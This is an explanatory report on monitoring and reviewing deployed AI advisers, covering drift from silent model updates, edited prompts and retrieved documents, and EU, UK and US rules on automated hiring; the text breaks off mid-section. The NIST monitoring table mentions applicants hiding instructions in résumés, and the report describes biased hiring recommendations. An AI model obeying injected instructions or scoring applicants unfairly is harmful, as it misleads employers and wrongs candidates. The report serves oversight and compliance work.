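# Continuing supervision of AI advisers at work: monitoring, review and the detection of drift

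## What is an AI adviser, and why does approval before use not settle the matter?

An AI adviser is an AI system whose proposals or opinions people in an organisation use when they decide or act. Today such a system usually runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) lists tasks that companies already give these models: comparing contracts with the organisation's guidelines, reconciling supplier invoices, summarising the history of technical incidents, and screening job applicants against stated requirements. Each proposal, opinion, ranking or draft is one output.

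A careful organisation tests and approves an adviser before anyone relies on it. Supervision after that point consists of monitoring, which repeatedly measures the adviser and how people use it, and review, in which a person or another model checks particular outputs against a stated standard. Both cost money, but they are needed because approval covers only one configuration on one date, tested on the cases the testers thought of.

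### How much weight the advice carries

An AI adviser has the least influence when it only informs a person. For example, a manager asks for the arguments for and against a supplier, considers them along with other information, and decides. In a second kind of use, a person still decides but usually accepts the adviser's recommendation. In a third, the adviser acts by itself, sending a rejection letter or paying a refund without anyone checking first. The same software can be used in any of these ways. Roy and colleagues give the example of a screening tool whose shortlist needs a recruiter's approval in one workflow but whose assessments feed an automated selection rule in another.

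An AI adviser that only informs decisions and one whose recommendations are usually accepted look identical on an organisation chart, because a person approves the decision in both cases. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. That figure is the top of a range and comes from an experiment, not from everyday recruiting. Still, a firm should know how often staff reject or change its adviser's recommendations (the override rate) before it concludes that the adviser is "only informing" them. The override rate can also fall after approval, as busy people get used to clicking "accept", even if nobody changes the software.

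### Two parties and two kinds of limit

The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. The provider typically controls the model. The deployer writes the standing instructions that go with every request, connects its own documents to the system and decides who may use the result. Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole arrangement, including the screening rules, the prompts, the form of the answer and the permissions. If they are right, a provider's published test results cannot replace the deployer's own.

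The adviser's outputs must stay within two kinds of limits. A legal limit binds the deployer even if nobody there has written it down, and the deployer cannot waive it. A declared principle is a standard of conduct that the deployer has stated in writing and that goes beyond what the law requires. The deployer can amend it or grant exceptions. A breach is any output or action that breaks a law or a declared principle. For example, if the law requires a shop to offer refunds for thirty days and the shop promises sixty, a draft letter refusing a refund on day forty is lawful but still a breach.

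Writing a principle into an AI adviser's instructions does not ensure that the adviser will follow it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese corporate setting and found that they favoured female applicants. Explicitly instructing the models to disregard gender did not reduce the bias in any of them. Removing the applicant's name from the prompt eliminated nearly all of it.

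### An invented company

The worked examples from here on use one fictional company with invented figures. Its adviser writes 20,000 outputs a month: assessments of job applicants, draft replies to customer complaints and opinions on contracts. Of these, 400 (2%) depart from a declared principle. Those 400 include 20 serious breaches (0.1% of all outputs), such as turning down an applicant for an unlawful reason.

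Nobody at the company knows these rates at the outset. Suppose its testers tried 500 typical cases before approval. Those cases would produce about ten departures from principle on average. The testers would almost certainly see some, so by approving the adviser the company accepted a certain number of them. The expected number of serious breaches in 500 cases is only 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. The company could test honestly, find no serious breaches, approve the adviser and then have 20 in the first month, even though the system had not changed.

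### Why the advice can change after approval

The provider can update the model without the deployer knowing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that a stable model name is little guarantee that the model has stayed the same. DeepSeek kept one model name for nineteen months while making ten documented releases under it. All nine providers offer versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model now in use is the one covered by the published safety tests.

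At the invented company, the hiring desk invites every applicant who scores above 70. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave résumés higher average scores than GPT-5.2 did, and three models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés. The study compared models and did not observe an update in use, but if a provider switched between models that differed this much and kept the same name, the change would alter who gets an interview even with the cut-off still at 70. Pinning a version helps for a while, but providers retire old versions, and faults in the service can change outputs even when the version stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one of its models.

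The deployer's own staff can have as large an effect by editing one line of text. Suppose someone in customer service, worried about costs, changes the adviser's instructions so that replies mention compensation only when the customer asks for it. The next morning's drafts are shorter and cost the company less, but they leave out a goodwill payment that the company has promised in writing to tell people about. Nobody retests the adviser because nobody thought of the edit as a change to the system. Abraham and Bucknall do count such edits as system changes, and propose that providers log and disclose every revision of these instructions. A deployer has the same reason to log its own.

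Changes to documents can also change the advice. Many advisers look up company files before answering, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a company update the information an adviser uses without retraining the model, but it also means that a single unreviewed file can change the advice. The invented company's lawyers replace their template for supplier contracts with one that contains an automatic renewal clause. The adviser then starts recommending automatic renewal for small suppliers, even though the company has promised not to lock them in.

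Researchers have found that consulting documents can also make a model less safe in general, but they disagree about why. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models did worse on refusal, bias and harmfulness once they could retrieve documents, and attributes this to the mere presence of retrieved text. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), 94.7% of the retrieved documents contained no harmful answer, yet unsafe replies became much more likely when the documents were unsafe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) objects that earlier work never controlled what the documents contained. Its experiments change one factor at a time, comparing no retrieval with random documents, on-topic documents and documents containing the exact answer. Much of this research concerns dangerous requests, such as those for malware, rather than everyday work such as supplier contracts. It still supports a modest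 practical point, that testing an adviser without the company's documents does not test the adviser staff will use.

Staff also start asking new kinds of question. The complaints adviser passed its tests on late deliveries and broken parts. Six months later, people are pasting in complaints that allege injury and asking whether to admit fault. The adviser's answers about late deliveries may be as good as ever, but the approval never covered injury complaints. Even on familiar questions, an adviser can perform better in tests than in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found a significant gap between the usual evaluation settings and real-world performance in reducing bias.

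An AI adviser's advice can become wrong because the law changes while the adviser stays the same. Suppose a legislature halves the time for which employers may keep the files of rejected applicants. If the adviser keeps proposing the old period, its advice will breach the law once the change takes effect, but will still count as correct in a test against last year's agreed answers.

Finally, the same input can produce different outputs even when nothing has changed. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the randomness should vanish, but in practice some remains. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 hard questions from real cases and asked models that were then leading, but are now old, which party should win. Even at temperature zero, the models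 sometimes picked different sides when asked the identical question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models that scored other models' answers flipped their verdicts at rates of 13.3% and 13.9% at a temperature of one, and 2.8% and 7.9% at zero. At the invented company, two managers could ask on the same afternoon whether a clause lets a supplier leave early and get opposite opinions.

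Other studies found much more consistent results. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model rated 11,020 pieces of customer feedback three times each. It gave 80.9% of them the same score every time, and nearly all the others varied by a single point. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports high reproducibility when models scored each job application four times. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. When a model must choose between two sides in a hard legal question, a small variation can reverse the answer, whereas on a rating scale it only shifts the score slightly. Even a slight shift matters at a cut-off, however. If the pass mark is 71, an applicant who scores 71 on one run and 70 on the next would pass the first time and fail the second.

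Only some of this is drift, which means a change over time in how the adviser behaves on comparable cases, relative to a baseline of its measured behaviour at approval. Model updates, edited instructions and replaced documents can all cause drift. A firm that looks only for drift will miss three other problems: new questions that the baseline doesn't cover, new laws that change the standard itself, and random variation that was already present at approval. It may also mistake random variation for drift. Chishti and colleagues saw one model's code pass every test one day and fail a test the next. They suspected that the provider had silently changed the model, but they concede that such a change can be hard to distinguish from ordinary randomness.

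### What organisations know about monitoring

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, surveyed current monitoring practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The survey drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues put total attendance at over 250, but their figures for the individual workshops (33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team arrived at six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies these categories to the invented company.

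| Category | NIST's question | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the adviser still assess the test applicants as it did at approval? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Does every office get answers, and does each answer leave a log entry? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Do staff read the draft replies before they send them? |
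| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can an applicant hide instructions in a résumé? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Do contract opinions follow current law and the company's written principles? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does one group of applicants fare worse over thousands of assessments? |

Compliance is the category most directly concerned with legal and ethical limits. It covers standards, controls and guidelines as well as laws, so it includes a declared principle once the company has written it down. But a company that monitored only compliance would miss a lot. A shift in the advice would show first in functionality monitoring, and human factors monitoring shows whether the person who approves an output has looked at it. Some unfair patterns appear only at the large scale that the last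 category covers.

Compliance and operational monitoring are the two categories that the workshops and the literature covered least. Rao and colleagues found that people mostly wanted better methods for monitoring functionality, while for compliance they struggled more to know what to monitor for. Participants complained that policy was complex and kept changing. One asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

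NIST AI 800-4 finds that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent". Its evidence comes from notes on unrecorded discussions and a literature search that closed in June 2025. This evidence documents well what practitioners felt they lacked at that time, but it doesn't show how well any given method works. Meanwhile, *Statement 38* of an Australian government standard already requires agencies to test their AI systems periodically after deployment, to monitor drift against metrics defined in advance, and to monitor compliance and how people and machines work together. NIST's participants were still asking how often to monitor, how far a system may stray from its baseline before someone intervenes, and who can act on the findings.

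## What does the law require once the adviser is in use?

Lawmakers have answered only some of the questions NIST's participants were asking. They have said something about who must be able to act, but have largely left deployers to decide how often to monitor and how much drift to tolerate. They have also repeatedly changed the dates on which the rules take effect. The most detailed continuing duties, in the European Union's AI Act, will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. In December 2026, a company that uses an AI adviser on job applicants in Europe is subject mainly to data protection and discrimination law. A new Colorado statute on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027.

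### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, which lie in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under employment, the annex names recruitment and selection; decisions on promotion, dismissal and working conditions; the allocation of tasks according to behaviour or personal traits; and the evaluation of performance. It also covers assessing people's creditworthiness. At the invented company, the adviser's assessments of job applicants would therefore be high-risk, but its opinions on supplier contracts and its draft replies to complaints ordinarily would not be, even though the same model writes all three.

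The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the deployer's continuing duties. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions for use. Suppose the instructions describe the hiring tool as an aid for ranking applications that a recruiter will then read. If the hiring desk lets the scores trigger rejections automatically, the company breaks this duty, however accurate the scores are. The deployer must also keep any input it controls relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

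The deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons", so it cannot hand the role to another model. These people need the competence, training, authority and support to do the job. A recruiter who can comment on a rejection but cannot hold it back would lack the necessary authority.

Deployers must also monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. Article 26 sets no monitoring interval, sample size or limit on acceptable drift, so much depends on how well the provider has written the instructions. If the provider tells users only to check outputs regularly, the deployer still has to work out what "regularly" means for 20,000 outputs a month.

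Monitoring can lead to a duty to stop using the system. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act). In the Act, a risk broadly means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a reviewer at the invented company notices that the adviser marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and that many of the gaps are maternity leave. The company would not have to prove discrimination over thousands of cases before this duty arose, because the Act requires only "reason to consider" that there may be a risk. A serious incident brings a stricter timetable, and the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

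Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise, which is short for hiring. If an applicant complained seven months after a rejection, a company that had kept its logs only for the minimum period could no longer show what the adviser had produced.

Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, including job applicants, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system. Banks and other financial institutions meet their monitoring duty under the Act if they comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law.

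None of this binds the invented company's hiring desk yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case says the extension gives businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still in development.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will come under the high-risk requirements only if it is substantially modified after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. A private employer that relied on this exemption would need to know when its provider had changed the system and by how much. It cannot learn this from the model name, which may stay the same when the system changes.

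The delay affects only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, which is a weaker duty than the earlier one to ensure it. Most of the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026.

### What already binds an employer in the EU

Until Article 26 applies, the main constraint on a hiring adviser in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that the EU, unlike the UK, has not loosened these limits for recruitment, although some member states authorise automated decisions in certain circumstances.

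A regulator may issue a warning about an AI tool even if the employer calls it advisory. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a Spanish case in which a company was considering a tool to analyse CVs, then score and rank the applications. The company told the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, that the tool only gave support, that it underwent periodic audits and that a human would always take the final decision. The AEPD still issued a warning, which is a preventive measure that imposes no sanction and does not require the regulator to be certain that a breach would occur.

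The AEPD accepted that the GDPR does not prohibit these tools and that they can make recruitment more consistent. But it required the company to build in safeguards at every stage, assess the risks, and tell candidates what part the tool plays in judging them. The company's assurance that a human would decide was not enough, because the AEPD also wanted that person to be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion the score had not already determined.

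Since 5 October 2026, Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 has required employers to inform each employee in writing when the employer uses algorithmic or automated decision-making systems. The duty generally applies to employment that lasts more than four weeks. If such a system decides working conditions, the employer must also explain the system's criteria and operating rules. Existing employees can request this information, and the employer must answer within 30 business days.

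Data protection authorities are likely to carry out more checks on automated hiring before the AI Act's hiring duties take effect. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a post on a compliance company's blog, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the authorities of the EU's member states, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action.

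### The UK, where "support" can turn out to be a decision

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions from 5 February 2026. The law used to prohibit these decisions with limited exceptions and now permits them with safeguards, as Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026) explains. The organisation must give people information about significant decisions and let them make representations, challenge the outcome and obtain human intervention.

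The general prohibition still applies to decisions that involve special category data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, these decisions are allowed only if the person gives explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Applicants often mention a disability or a union post in a résumé, so the relaxation may be less useful for a hiring adviser than it first appears.

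According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the safeguards apply only when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The ICO, until recently the Information Commissioner's Office, is the data protection regulator. It was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, with its regulatory functions unchanged (ICO, 2026).

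The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* counts a person as meaningfully involved only if they have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who simply applies the system's result does not count. The people who designed the scoring or set its weights do not count either, because they did so before any particular candidate applied.

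The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) is that many employers believe they pass this test when they probably do not. The report is based on evidence from over 30 employers who talked to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most regarded their tools as decision support and required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. Yet the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

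The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager using it has been trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The same hiring round can therefore include human decisions about successful candidates and solely automated rejections of others.

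This evidence can't give a rate for British employers, because the employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit or investigate them, and the ICO's summary gives no number, only "many". But firms with something to hide could stay out, which makes it harder to blame the result on a few careless ones. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, which reported that 37% automated rejections entirely. The survey is commercial, but its result is consistent with the ICO's finding.

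Employers now have two lawful options. They can make sure that a person meaningfully considers every candidate, including those with low scores, which takes the decisions outside these rules. Or they can accept that the tool decides and provide the safeguards. The ICO also expects them to monitor for bias, and Dechert says this includes monthly reviews.

The ICO's detailed guidance on these requirements still appears to be a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the ICO had indicated that the final version would follow in the summer. The timetable in the ICO's *Technology* later gave "Winter 2026", and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

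A statutory code of practice will come later, probably not before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant proceedings, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance. An employer cannot wait for either document, because the Act's rules have applied since February.

### American banks and the gap in their guidance

The United States has no uniform federal framework for AI at work, but banks have had official guidance on supervising their models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7. That letter dealt with model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to announce the new guidance to the national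 banks it supervises.

The guidance covers the validation and monitoring of models, governance, and products bought from vendors, but it excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. It therefore covers a statistical credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads the same loan application and writes an opinion on it, even if the loan officer gives the opinion more weight than the score.

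A bank could still choose to apply the same discipline to its language model. Applying it to the credit score is also largely voluntary, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and the OCC says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. As of April, they planned to ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

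### Colorado's new law and the rest of the states

Colorado adopted the first comprehensive state AI statute in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on 14 May 2026. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the legislature dropped a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management programme for deployers, an annual impact assessment and a duty to report to the Attorney General within 90 days. Those were the provisions that would have forced a deployer to keep examining its system, whereas the new Act deals mainly with what happens around each decision.

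Colorado's law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. These are decisions that materially affect a person's access to opportunities, or the terms on which they are offered, in fields such as employment, lending, insurance, housing and education. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), for the law to apply, the system's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also influence the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

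According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), the Act has no general exception for employers who have a person review the AI's output, because a score can affect the result even when that person considers it carefully.

The Attorney General's interim draft rules of 6 October went further. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the law would presume that the tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its score or recommendation and the decision matched it. The employer could rebut the presumption. In one of the draft's examples, the presumption applies even to a manager who interviews every candidate for promotion and reads every file.

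Jones Walker sets out four duties for deployers:

- They must give clear notice before they use the tool in such a decision.
- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must explain in plain language what they decided and what part the tool played.
- If the person asks, they must explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and offer meaningful human review, as far as commercially reasonable.
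- They must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision.

The October draft would also have given them 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (1 December 2026) reports that Colorado has adopted the implementing rules. It also reports that a tool may materially influence a decision if the person responsible reviews its output, or if someone uses the output to filter or narrow the information considered. The Act could therefore cover an employer whose manager mainly interviews the applicants at the top of an AI ranking.

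Enforcement may start after the duties take effect. In April the AI company xAI sued the Attorney General over the 2024 statute, and the federal court's order in that case also covers the statute that replaced it. Jones Walker explains that the Attorney General will not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file that request. On that wording, the Attorney General might never pursue an employer for failing to give notice in January 2027. Once enforcement begins, employers will generally get 60 days to cure a curable violation, until that provision expires at the start of 2030.

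The Act gives rejected applicants no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights. Developers and deployers can be liable under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act for decisions that a covered tool materially influenced, and a court divides liability according to fault. Contract terms that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of such a tool are void, so an employer cannot shift that risk to its supplier.

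Barnes & Thornburg notes that California, Connecticut and Illinois have also adopted measures on automated employment decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, introduced bias audits for automated hiring tools. A national employer with one central hiring system may therefore need different notices and procedures for applicants in different states and cities.

### One hiring adviser in three offices

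Suppose the invented company recruits in Lyon, Manchester and Denver with the same adviser and cut-off score of 70. A recruiter receives a list of the applicants who score below 70 and rejects them all with one click. One applicant in each city scores 58, and nobody opens any of the three applications.

| | Lyon | Manchester | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the rejection; the company needs one of its narrow exceptions | The company may reject on the score if it provides the safeguards and uses no special category data | The new Act does not yet apply; discrimination law does |
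| What changes if a recruiter properly weighs every application | The decision leaves Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies | The decision leaves the automated-decision rules, but the rest of the UK GDPR still applies | The new Act will still apply from January if the score influences the result |
| Next change | AI Act duties on 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems applies | Final ICO guidance, then a statutory code | Notice, explanation, review and record duties on 1 January 2027 |

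In Lyon and Manchester, the company could solve much of its problem by having recruiters read the low-scoring applications and giving them the time and power to disagree with the scores. In Denver that would be good practice, but the company would still have to notify the applicant beforehand and provide an explanation within 30 days.

The company could use the same process in all three offices. It would tell applicants about the adviser in advance, have a person weigh every application, explain each rejection and keep the records for three years. That is more than each office strictly needs, but it would probably be easier to run than three procedures that change on different dates. The company would have to check that three years is within European limits on keeping personal data.

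Even this process would not show whether the adviser's scores had shifted since approval. Colorado's list of deployer duties does not include periodic testing of the system, and until December 2027 a private employer in Lyon has no such duty under Article 26 either. Discrimination law still makes the company responsible for the result of a shift, so the company has a strong reason to look for one, but these rules give little guidance on how.

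### Advice that no specific AI rule reaches

Much of what the company's adviser writes falls outside all of these AI rules. An opinion on renewing a supplier's contract or a memo on entering a new market does not decide anything about an individual's job, credit or education. Draft replies to complaints are usually outside the rules too, because complaints about ordinary purchases are not among the AI Act's high-risk purposes or in Colorado's list of fields. Colorado also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. The UK's rules on automated decisions do not apply when an employee really considers the draft and decides what to send, although a fully automated refusal might be significant enough for them to apply.

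Ordinary law applies to all of these outputs. If a draft reply tells a customer that she has no right to a refund when the law gives her one, the company that sends it breaks consumer law, even if software wrote it. Discrimination law applies if the adviser proposes smaller goodwill payments to customers with foreign names. A complaint that describes an injury contains health data, which privacy law protects whether a person or a model processes it. More automation does not reduce the company's responsibility. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that when the ICO called for evidence on AI agents in October 2026, its director of technology regulation said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

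An adviser can also become subject to regulation without any change to its software. A recruiter in Denver might use the complaints team's drafting assistant to summarise forty résumés, and that alone could fall within Colorado's exclusion for summaries. If she then asks which applicants look strongest, the answer is a ranking. The October draft rules treated a list from "strongest" to "weakest" the same way as a numeric score.

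Barnes & Thornburg advises employers to list the AI tools their staff use, including public chatbots that nobody has formally approved. The company would have to keep updating the list, because one made in January would not include a tool the recruiter started using in June.

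## How does a declared principle become something a reviewer can check?

No AI-specific rule covers most of the invented company's replies to complaints, so the company's own promises matter a great deal there. One promise is "We treat customers fairly". A reviewer with only that sentence as a guide has to decide what fairness means, and another reviewer may decide differently. If one reviewer fails 3% of the replies in March and the other fails 6% in April, nobody can tell whether the adviser got worse.

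British financial firms have worked for years under a rule with almost the same wording. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), their regulator, requires each firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". The law firm TLT reports criticism that this rule has not improved outcomes for consumers, partly because "fairness" is too vague. The FCA's *Fair treatment of customers* breaks the idea into six outcomes, such as clear information before and after a sale and no unreasonable barriers to making a complaint. It also warns that a satisfied customer has not necessarily been treated fairly, so a firm can't use satisfaction scores as a substitute for checking these outcomes.

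Six outcomes are still too broad to score. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review of firms' practice, praises a firm that defined good outcomes for each key product and described what customers should experience when they join, use the service and leave. Firms that had only a broad definition and a list of indicators struggled to show whether outcomes were good or bad.

### Writing one criterion

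The first step is to choose a situation. Suppose the company has promised to pay €10 to any customer whose order arrives more than five working days late, and to tell those customers about the payment. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits organisational policies into three parts: when the rule applies, which part of the reply it governs, and what it requires or forbids. Here the rule applies to complaints about orders that late, governs the part of the reply about compensation, and requires the reply to disclose the payment.

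The next step is to write a question that a reviewer can answer. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses yes/no questions about a single property, specific enough for a human auditor to answer from the record alone. One example is "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" A question about whether the response complies with all relevant securities regulations is too broad and has to be broken into smaller ones. The paper also allows a third verdict, "not applicable", which covers both a rule that doesn't apply and a record with too little information to judge. The company should keep those two cases separate, because missing information may mean that someone has to look further.

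The company's entry for this one criterion might read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Reply to a complaint about an order that arrived more than five working days late |
| Question | Does the reply tell the customer that she can claim €10? |
| Example that passes | "Your order was eight working days late, so you can claim €10 by answering this email." |
| Example that fails | "We are sorry for the delay and hope you enjoy your order." |
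| Borderline case | The reply only links to the compensation page. Ruling: fail, because the customer has to open another page to learn that the payment exists. |
| Severity | Ordinary; serious if the reply denies that any payment is due |
| Owner and version | Head of customer service; version 1, in force from 1 March |

Fair treatment needs several such entries, including one on whether the reply explains how to take the complaint further. Keeping the reason for each ruling helps reviewers decide the next unusual case. For example, a reply that mentions the payment only in an attachment would fail for the same reason.

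People find it hard to write these questions without looking at examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. The company could therefore grade fifty old replies before it settles the wording. It also needs one agreed list of questions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts who independently wrote scoring criteria for the same business questions averaged 10.7 criteria per question, and any two lists for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

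Two severity grades are probably enough to begin with. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators judging 25 replies agreed on 84% when they chose between two verdicts and on 68% when they used a five-level scale. The sample is small, but a company that wants five grades should first check that its reviewers can tell them apart.

### When two requirements collide

Several rules may apply to a single customer message. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 human-labelled exchanges from one company's deployed chatbots. More than one policy applied in 476 of them, and the chatbots got 29.0% of those wrong, compared with 9.4% of the exchanges where a single policy applied. A company that tested its criteria only one at a time would miss many of the errors that occur when several apply together.

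Even carefully written principles can contradict each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI instructs models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid certain harms. When a request had a plausible research use but carried some risk, answering could break the second instruction and refusing could break the first.

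A company can settle most conflicts between principles in advance by setting an order of precedence. The law comes first, followed by the company's own principles in a written ranking. If the ranking doesn't settle a case, the adviser refers it to a named person. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes conflict, where principles point to different answers, from indifference, where no principle favours either answer. A ranking can resolve conflict but not indifference, so the company needs the referral step even if its ranking is complete.

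Putting the law first also guards against using past practice as the standard. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured how closely models reproduced organisations' decision policies. They caution that a closer match is not always desirable in consumer credit, because past lending decisions may contain discriminatory patterns.

Suppose a customer writes that her heater has stopped working and asks whether this is a known fault. The complaint file contains an engineer's finding that thermostats in her batch fail early, the names of two other customers with the same problem, and emails in which the company and its supplier argue about who will pay. The company has a principle of candour, which is to tell customers the cause of a problem if the company knows it, and a principle of confidentiality, which is to keep other people's details and the company's dealings with suppliers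 private.

The reply should leave out other customers' names, because the company has no lawful reason to give her their personal data. The law may also require a safety warning if the fault is dangerous, whatever the company's principles are. Where the law doesn't decide, the company has ranked candour about a customer's own purchase above the privacy of its commercial dealings. The reply should therefore tell her that thermostats in her batch are known to fail and what remedy she has. It can leave out the argument over payment, because she doesn't need that to understand what happened to her heater. If the engineer only suspects the thermostat and the company's lawyers have asked staff not to discuss the cause, the ranking gives no clear answer and the draft should go to a person.

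The reviewer can then work from a short list for this case: the reply must include the known fault and the remedy, and must leave out the names and the supplier emails. Liu and colleagues call such a list a handling contract. A reviewer can use it to catch replies that disclose too little, such as one that refuses to discuss the fault, and replies that disclose too much, such as one that attaches the whole file.

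### Do two people read the criterion the same way?

To find out whether a criterion is clear, two people can score the same outputs separately and compare their verdicts before they discuss them. The simplest measure is the share on which they agree, but this flatters them when nearly everything passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

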